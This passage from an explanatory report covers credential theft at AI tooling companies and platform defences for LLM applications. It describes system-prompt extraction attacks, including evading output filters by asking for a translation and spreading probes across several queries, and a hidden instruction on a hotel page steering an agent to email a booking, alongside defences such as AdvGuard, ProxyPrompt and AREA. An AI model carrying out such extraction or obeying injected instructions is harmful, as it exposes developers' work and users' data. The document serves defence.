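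OpenCode linked the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack". In distillation, someone trains a cheaper model on many answers from an expensive one. Stolen keys would help with this, especially in countries where American models are restricted. But in a post reproduced in Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to describing a theft of API keys as distillation and questioned how the volume related to model training. A reseller of the kind Google described would also produce heavy use across several providers, so the bills alone don't show whether the keys were used for distillation.

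By 20 October OpenCode had not explained how the attackers got in, how it had stored the keys or how widely the attackers had misused them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026). Nor had it said how many people the 1.4% represented. In July its chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users for OpenCode as a whole. Applying the 1.4% to that total gives 182,000 people, which is probably far too many because Console is a separate paid service.

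The storage question matters because the keys still worked. A company moving users off an old system can delete each user's keys from it as that user moves, then ask users to replace their keys once the move is complete. OpenCode has not explained why this system still held working keys, or whether it still needed them to serve anyone.

### Other breaches of the same kind

In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a chatbot owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) describes an attack with more steps, which became public in April 2026. An employee of the hosting company Vercel had connected a Google work account to a product made by Context.ai, an AI analytics firm. Attackers broke into Context.ai and stole the token for that account. They used it to get into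 Vercel and read credentials stored by a limited group of Vercel's customers, who had no dealings with Context.ai.

### Stolen keys and stolen tokens compared

| Stolen credential | Main cost | Reach | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-provider key (OpenCode) | Charges, up to $1,700 in the cases reported | One paid account | The owner or the provider |
| User's GitHub token (Composio) | Exposed or altered code, with no known total | Whatever the user can open, within the token's scope | The user, GitHub, or the broker through GitHub |
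| Broker's API key (Composio) | Outages for developers, plus any misuse | Potentially every account connected to one project | The broker |

The loss from a stolen model key can be large, as when METR lost $600,000 in credits, but it appears on a usage report and the provider can refund it. A thief who reads a private repository or inbox generates no charge, so the owner may never find out, and the disclosure can't be undone.

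Providers sometimes spot leaked keys before the breached company discloses the breach. One Vercel customer reported that OpenAI warned him about an exposed key nine days before Vercel's disclosure, although Trend Micro cautions that this is a single public report.

A GitHub token can give access to other people's repositories as well as those of the account that issued it. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports on a campaign in November in which an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials from 4,837 accounts to open test requests in 61,764 repositories. Of these, 10,431 belonged to other people who had given the account's owner access. In over 1,800 repositories, malware then ran and sent the attacker more secrets, such as cloud credentials. The report does not connect the campaign with Composio, but it shows what someone could do with 5,001 GitHub tokens with write access.

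An owner who knows a key has been stolen can easily revoke it, but a forgotten key can keep working for years. Cybernews' *Hackers have it too easy* describes a scan of public GitHub code that found 543,699 working credentials, half of them exposed for more than two years. Many owners had not revoked their leaked keys, but because the scan counted only credentials that still worked, it does not show how long a typical leaked key lasts.

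Changing a password does not cancel an OAuth token, as Trend Micro points out, so a user who changes their password may still be exposed. But a broker can revoke thousands of tokens in a day without involving users, as Composio did.

Neither kind of revocation reverses changes a thief has already made. In the November campaign, the attacker's script altered the access rules of victims' cloud accounts so that the attacker could sign in again even after the owners replaced every secret. Help Net Security warns that owners have to find and remove these changes in each cloud account separately.

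## Safeguards that platform operators can give developers

Revoking a stolen credential limits the damage, but platform operators can also prevent some thefts and make others less profitable. Everyone agrees that credentials need protection, but people disagree about whether instructions do, and the answer affects how much an operator should spend on hiding them.

### Whether instructions are worth hiding

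OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of the foundation's list of ten major security risks for language-model applications, advises developers not to treat instructions as a secret or use them as a security control, because a leak does serious harm only if the instructions contain something that belongs elsewhere. For example, a banking chatbot's instructions might mention a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who reads this might try to talk the model into approving more, but knowing the limit won't help if the bank's server enforces it. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules anyway by using the application and observing its responses.

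In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including the GPT Store, Poe and Coze, and found that 1,064 of the 1,200 (88.7%) leaked their instructions. About 1.6% of the leaking applications, or roughly 17, exposed an access secret such as an API key. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had pasted a key for Amap, a mapping service, into its instructions. Stronger defences against extraction would have made that key harder to get, but keeping it in a separate credential store would have prevented the model from accessing it at all.

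Developers who want their instructions protected are mostly worried about copying. In *There's No Way to Protect Custom GPT Instructions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one participant complained that a builder can spend 10 to 50 hours writing good instructions and have them stolen in ten minutes. A post about building a game explained that the time goes into decisions such as when the AI should step in and when a player has won. Some researchers also see instructions as worth protecting. *Opening A Pandora's Box* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls them the intellectual property of a GPT's developer, and *PSM* (2025) argues that marketplaces for prompts have made leakage an economic risk.

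Others in the thread repeated the argument that only a connected API has lasting value, and added that better models would soon make finely tuned instructions irrelevant. That is plausible for carefully chosen wording, but less convincing for rules that record what the developer knows. For example, a better model would not necessarily choose the travel assistant's 55-minute minimum for connections by itself.

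The two positions are compatible because one concerns security and the other concerns property, and something can be public and still be owned, as a published novel is. A developer can design the application so that a leak endangers no account, and still want an operator to make copying harder.

The positions conflict on one point of law, because a developer who took OWASP's advice as a reason to stop hiding the instructions would weaken any trade secret claim. Developers are safer if they assume the instructions will leak but still make some effort to hide them.

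Operators disagree on how to classify these leaks. When Yang and colleagues reported their results, Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI acknowledged the report but states in its public policy that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program".

### Filtering replies and questions

The simplest filter blocks any reply that shares a run of five tokens with the instructions. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested such a filter in 2023 and found it insufficient, because an attacker can ask for the text in another form. For example, a French translation shares almost no runs of words with an English original, and the attacker can translate it back.

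In *ProxyPrompt*, by Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026), the same kind of filter protected only 42.80% of 264 combinations of model and instructions. It did worse on larger models, which follow an attacker's encoding rules more reliably. It also blocked good answers, reducing accuracy on a set of maths problems to 38% of its previous level on a large model and to 5% on a smaller one. The instructions for these problems contained worked examples, so correct solutions probably repeated some of their phrasing. The travel assistant would have a similar problem whenever it correctly told a traveller to allow 55 minutes between flights.

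*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2025) replaces the word comparison with a statistical test of how likely the reply would be if it leaked the instructions. If the test detects a leak, the system writes a new reply from a dummy prompt instead of refusing. If it refused, an attacker could guess a sentence from the instructions, ask the application to repeat it, and learn from the refusal that the guess was right.

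The test is also meant to catch leaks in answers to innocent questions. An earlier version, *PromptKeeper* (2024), gives "How can you help me?" as an example, since a helpful answer may describe much of what is in the instructions.

Operators can also check the question before the model sees it. *Proxy Barrier* (2025) first sends the question to a second model whose only task is to repeat it. If that model does something else, the question probably contains an instruction strong enough to override the developer's, so the system blocks it. The highest reported effectiveness is 98.8%. A harmless-sounding question about what the application does would presumably pass, because the second model could repeat it.

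An attacker may spread an extraction over several questions, none of which looks suspicious alone. Someone might ask about an application's guidelines and later ask for their precise wording. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built a system called AdvGuard to detect such sequences:

1. A small classifier reads each question alone and blocks obvious attempts.
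2. AdvGuard turns each remaining question into a vector and finds the most similar earlier question. If the similarity is above a threshold, it links the two.
3. A statistical filter picks out groups of questions with unusually strong links.
4. A neural network trained on such groups decides whether the user is probing for instructions or, for example, just refining a request.

AdvGuard detected between 91.14% and 100% of extraction queries in mixed traffic, with a false alarm rate of at most 3.4%. It took about 33 milliseconds per query, a delay few users would notice. In separate tests, it almost always detected kinds of attack that were absent from its training data.

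The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose the travel assistant received 10,000 honest questions and ten attacks in a week, and 3.4% of the honest questions set off an alarm. The system might catch all ten attacks, but it would also block 340 honest questions. An operator could reduce the annoyance by first slowing a suspicious session or applying a stricter reply filter, before blocking it.

Nayan and colleagues exclude attacks split across several accounts and attacks hidden in documents or tool results. AdvGuard also does not check the replies, so a developer cannot tell from an alarm whether anything leaked.

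### Instructions that a model can use but not recite

A model converts every token into a vector before it processes the text. ProxyPrompt replaces the vectors for the developer's instructions with different ones that produce similar answers but do not correspond to readable words. Zhuang and colleagues released the first version in May 2025.

The method starts with random tokens and adjusts their vectors to reduce the sum of two errors:

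total error = answer error + decoy error

The answer error measures how much the new vectors change the application's answers to ordinary questions. The decoy error measures how far the application's reply to a request for its instructions differs from a decoy sentence chosen by the developer. Reducing the answer error keeps the application useful, while reducing the decoy error makes extraction attempts return the decoy instead of the instructions. The developer needs sample questions but no collection of known attacks. Zhuang and colleagues used 100 samples for each application.

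They then attacked each of the 264 combinations with 193 queries from earlier research. Fourteen combinations leaked, which gives ProxyPrompt a protection rate of 94.70%. All 14 had been set up to classify text, and they revealed their general purpose rather than their detailed rules. Performance stayed between 93% and 101% of its original level.

A developer who uses ChatGPT cannot apply this method alone because it requires access to the model's internals. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that operators offer it as a service, much as OpenAI lets customers fine-tune models without giving them the models' parameters. A developer who later changes the protected instructions would have to run the process again, but the researchers found that developers could add non-sensitive instructions to a protected prompt without retraining.

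Yang and colleagues found greater drawbacks with related methods. PromptObfuscation also replaces the instructions with trained vectors, and SysVec inserts vectors inside the model. The researchers' own method, AREA, keeps the readable instructions and adds trained vectors after a defensive sentence. The table gives their results on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, as scored by another model.

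| Defence | Leakage (1–10, lower is better) | Usefulness of replies (1–10, higher is better) | Preparation per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive sentence only | 6.14 | 7.64 | None |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | Not measured |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 38.6 minutes |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 29.7 minutes |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 9.2 minutes |

PromptKeeper reduced leakage more on the two other models in the main test, but usefulness was low with those models too. Yang and colleagues explain that harmless answers to open-ended questions vary so much that the statistical test wrongly flags some of them as leaks.

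The results for PromptObfuscation are harder to reconcile with those of Zhuang and colleagues, who found almost no loss of performance when they tested a simplified version of ProxyPrompt that they describe as similar to PromptObfuscation. The difference may be that most of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks were narrow, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whereas Yang and colleagues used instructions for a wide range of applications. In a later trial, PromptObfuscation preserved a chatbot with a simple persona but badly damaged one with many rules, which the travel assistant more closely resembles. Yang and colleagues did not test ProxyPrompt itself.

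AREA is based on an observation about attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it chooses the next one. In successful attacks, the model gave little weight to the defensive sentence and much more to the attacker's question. AREA's training therefore includes this penalty:

penalty = −ln(D / U)

D is the average attention to the defensive sentence's tokens, and U is the average attention to the user's tokens. The penalty is 1.39 if D is a quarter of U, and zero if they are equal. Other training terms teach the model to refuse attacks and keep its ordinary answers unchanged.

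The times in the table are for one H200, a powerful AI chip. At 9.2 minutes each, three million applications would need 460,000 hours of chip time, so an operator would be more likely to offer AREA on request than to apply it to every application. Repeated attacks can also weaken AREA. When the researchers used the true instructions to pick the best attacks in each round, the leaked text's similarity in meaning to the original rose to about 0.67 after 90 rounds. Most of the leaked text paraphrased the instructions rather than revealing the developer's exact wording, but a paraphrase may be enough to build a competing application.

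Such representations do not prevent a rival from imitating the application's visible behavior. They can also hide harmful instructions from outsiders, as Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge. An operator that offers them should therefore keep the readable originals for its own reviewers.

### Checks, markers and takedowns

A platform operator can search for copies much more effectively than outside researchers because it has every application's instructions, the dates they changed and the accounts that published them. It could compare each new submission with existing applications before publication. On a platform with three million applications, this would take at most three million comparisons per submission, whereas comparing every pair would take about 4.5 trillion. An index of similar texts would reduce the number per submission further.

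A check for clones should give more weight to matching instructions than to matching names, which often coincide by chance. When Xie and colleagues searched for variants of the names of ten popular GPTs, 106 of the 206 applications they found matched a GPT called "Python". Two builders whose long instructions match may both have used the same public template, and the first to upload a text may have copied it from another platform. A reviewer should look at both applications before the operator rejects one.

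Developers can help by including markers, which are unusual details that serve only to identify a copy. The travel assistant's developer might tell it to use an odd but harmless phrase whenever someone asks about a particular small airport. If a suspected clone uses the same phrase, the developer has evidence of copying without seeing the clone's instructions. If each marker had a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in an unrelated application, three independent markers would appear together by chance once in a million. A copyist who notices the markers can delete them, and rewriting the instructions is also likely to remove them.

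An operator could also vary a few words of the instructions for each account, then use those differences to trace leaked text to the account that extracted it. OpenEvidence would have needed this kind of evidence to connect its prompt with Pathway. But anyone with access to two accounts could compare their versions and remove the differences.

Verifying builders makes it harder for them to pose as a known company, but it does not show that they wrote an application's instructions. When OpenAI opened the GPT Store, it required builders to verify a name or a website for their profile. The operator in the tapgpts complaints appeared in the store under its own web address.

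For copies that get through, the remaining safeguard is a takedown. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act shields a host from liability for what its users upload if the host meets certain conditions, including prompt removal after a proper notice. Shen and colleagues call OpenAI's efforts inadequate and write that US copyright law obliges it to remove infringing knowledge files, though removal is a condition of this protection rather than a direct duty. If the accused builder formally disputes the notice, the host must generally restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

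A developer who files a notice about copied instructions usually cannot see the other application's instructions. The operator can, so it could compare the two versions and their dates, then tell both developers what it found without showing either the other's instructions. The Act does not require operators to do this, but without such a comparison many developers could complain only about copied names, images and descriptions.

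### Credentials that are harder to misuse

Operators can already keep credentials outside the model's context, but this doesn't protect a key that a developer pastes into the instructions. Many services issue keys with a recognisable prefix and length, so an operator can search for them when a developer saves the application. If it finds one, it can refuse to publish the application and point the developer to the credential store. This check might have caught the Amap key in the travel planner.

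A credential should also permit as little as possible. The travel assistant needs to read one customer's bookings, so a token that can cancel them adds risk without benefit. OWASP recommends dividing tasks that need different levels of access among several agents, each with the fewest privileges it needs. For the travel assistant, one agent could read hotel pages and another could look up bookings and send email. An agent that read a hidden instruction on a hotel page would then lack the tools to carry it out, but the attack could still succeed if it passed the instruction on and the other agent followed it.

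Short lifetimes make a stolen access token less useful. If the token expires after ten minutes, someone who buys it the next day can't use it. But the platform has to renew access while the user is away, so it keeps a longer-lived refresh token, which needs at least as much protection.

A sender-bound token works only for the program that received it. In one design, called DPoP, the program creates a private key and a matching public key, and the sign-in service ties the token to the public key. For each request, the program signs a short statement of the address, method and time. The outside service checks the signature against the public key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. Lodderstedt and colleagues' guide to OAuth security recommends such tokens.

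Sender binding would have made tokens copied from a broker such as Composio much less useful on the attacker's own computer. It might not have helped while the attacker could run code inside Composio, because that code might have been able to request valid signatures. A broker also cannot add sender binding unless the outside service supports it.

### Which application is calling

The fare service might want to accept the travel assistant's key only from the travel assistant. OpenAI publishes the network addresses from which ChatGPT calls Actions, so the service could start by rejecting requests that use the key but come from any other address.

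Checking that calls come from OpenAI's addresses stops a thief who uses the stolen key in a script, but not one who builds a custom GPT and stores the key there. OpenAI would send the thief's calls from the same addresses as the developer's, so the fare service could not tell from the address which application made a call.

An identifier in a header would help only if outsiders could not forge it. The usual solution is a signature made with a secret that the sender and the service share:

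signature = HMAC(secret, time + request)

HMAC combines the secret with the text to produce a short code. The service repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the codes differ or the timestamp is too old. The request does not contain the secret, so someone who reads the request in a log cannot sign a new one.

A platform could include its own identifier for the application in the signed text. If the thief's GPT used the stolen key, the fare service would receive the wrong identifier and reject the request. The same check would stop a clone from using the original's connection. It would not stop a stranger from asking the genuine travel assistant for 5,000 fares, because those requests come from the right application.

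### Confirmation, limits and logs

According to OpenAI's production notes for Actions, a developer can mark an operation as consequential. ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every call to that operation and does not offer to approve future calls automatically. This suits an email tool, where the user can check the recipient, but it would be tiresome for fare searches. Users who face many prompts may also stop reading them.

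A rate or spending limit on the developer's own server, such as 30 searches a day for each traveller, restricts only use through the assistant. A thief can bypass it by sending the stolen key straight to the fare service. Only the fare service can limit that use, so the developer should also set a cap on the account there.

Suppose the assistant normally costs $60 a day and the developer caps the account at $120. A script running 50 searches a second would reach the cap in two minutes, and every traveller's search would then fail until the next day. The developer would lose $120 and a day's business, instead of the $86,400 that a day of these searches would cost without a cap. An alert at $80 might give the developer time to replace the key before the account reaches the cap, but not if the script is this fast.

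Developers can use logs to see which of these things happened. The builder of a custom GPT cannot read users' conversations, so the useful logs are on the API's side. They should include the time, the operation, the application, a pseudonym for the user, and refused requests, which METR's dashboard had not shown to everyone. They should leave out credentials, which attackers could otherwise steal from the logs.

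If the outside service lets a developer have two working keys at once, the developer can test a new key before deleting the old one.

### The travel assistant before and after

Suppose the developer rebuilds the fare search and the booking lookup on an MCP server, where travellers sign in. The server keeps the fare-search key in a separate credential store and counts each traveller's searches. It uses a separate OAuth token for each traveller's bookings. The email tool requires confirmation, and the developer also sets the $120 cap at the fare service.

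| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller types someone else's customer number | The booking service returns that person's record | The tool takes no customer number and returns the signed-in traveller's bookings |
| A script asks for 5,000 fares in the chat | The developer pays $100 | Each account gets 30 searches, costing $0.60 a day |
| A thief uses the fare-search key directly | The bill can reach $86,400 in a day | The bill stops at $120, and searches fail until the next day |
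| A hotel page tells the model to email a booking | The email may go out unnoticed | The traveller sees the recipient and can refuse |
| A rival asks for the instructions | The model may recite all 900 words | The same, unless the operator offers filters or a protected representation |

The developer could make the first four changes without any new research. The change in the last row depends on the operator, which is why developers still rely so much on defensive prompts to prevent extraction.

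### What the platforms provide

OpenAI gives Actions encrypted storage for keys, per-user sign-in and confirmation prompts. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, unlike ChatGPT, lets the builder's own sign-in routine handle users' tokens, as the CoPhish attack showed. Microsoft's consent rules are its main safeguard, but they help a company with an attentive administrator more than a developer who sells to the public.

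After its breach, Composio took measures such as masking tokens and tying keys to known network addresses. These would have been more useful before the breach, and other brokers could adopt them now.

The Model Context Protocol has authorisation rules but no central operator to enforce them. The rules build on OAuth and require PKCE. A server must check that each token was issued for it, and it may not pass the token to another API. The travel assistant's server therefore needs a separate token for the booking service. But authorisation is optional, so a server that is open to everyone can still comply with the protocol. The rules also do not protect the fare-search key, which the server uses for its own calls to the fare service.

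| Safeguard | Threat addressed | Who can offer it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and replies | Extraction | The operator, or a developer who runs the server | Encoded text, multiple accounts, blocked honest questions |
| Protected representation | Word-for-word extraction | An operator with access to the model's internals | Paraphrase and imitation |
| Markers | Copies that are hard to prove | The developer; the operator for account-specific versions | Rewritten copies |
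| Builder verification | Impersonation | OpenAI for its store | Copyists with their own name or website |
| Duplicate checks and takedowns | Clones | The operator; OpenAI accepts complaints | Rewording, other platforms, disputes over authorship |
| Separate credential storage | Disclosure of keys by the model | OpenAI, Composio and other platforms | Break-ins at the store, misuse through the application |
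| Per-user OAuth with narrow permissions | Access to other people's data | OpenAI, Microsoft, Composio and MCP servers | Malicious applications that users approve |
| Tokens bound to a server or sender | Reuse of stolen tokens | MCP for the server; outside services for the sender | Attackers who control the program that holds the token |
| Signed application identifier | Stolen keys used in another application | Platform and outside service together | Misuse through the genuine application |
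| User confirmation | Actions triggered by hidden instructions | OpenAI for Actions | Careless users and users who are the attackers |
| Rate and spending limits | Large bills | Outside services; the developer's server for its own users | Outages, slow theft of data |
| Logs and revocation | Continued misuse | Outside services and brokers | Harm done before anyone notices |

### Duties that stay with the developer

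A platform operator cannot know which bookings each customer may read, so the developer, or the service that holds the bookings, has to write that rule and enforce it outside the model. The developer also has to choose the permissions, mark the operations that need confirmation and set the spending cap, because a platform's defaults may suit a weather forecast better than a paid fare search.

A developer who is concerned about copying should keep dated drafts of the instructions and a private list of any markers. These records are useful in a takedown dispute and take almost no effort to keep. The developer should also have the right to use every knowledge file.

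Developers benefit from recording in advance where each credential is stored, what it can do and how to cancel it. Composio's customers had to find out these details over a weekend. The travel assistant's developer could practise by replacing the fare-search key on a quiet morning and timing how long the assistant takes to recover.

A developer who moves the fare search from an Action to an MCP server also has to install security updates and read the logs, or pay another company to do it.
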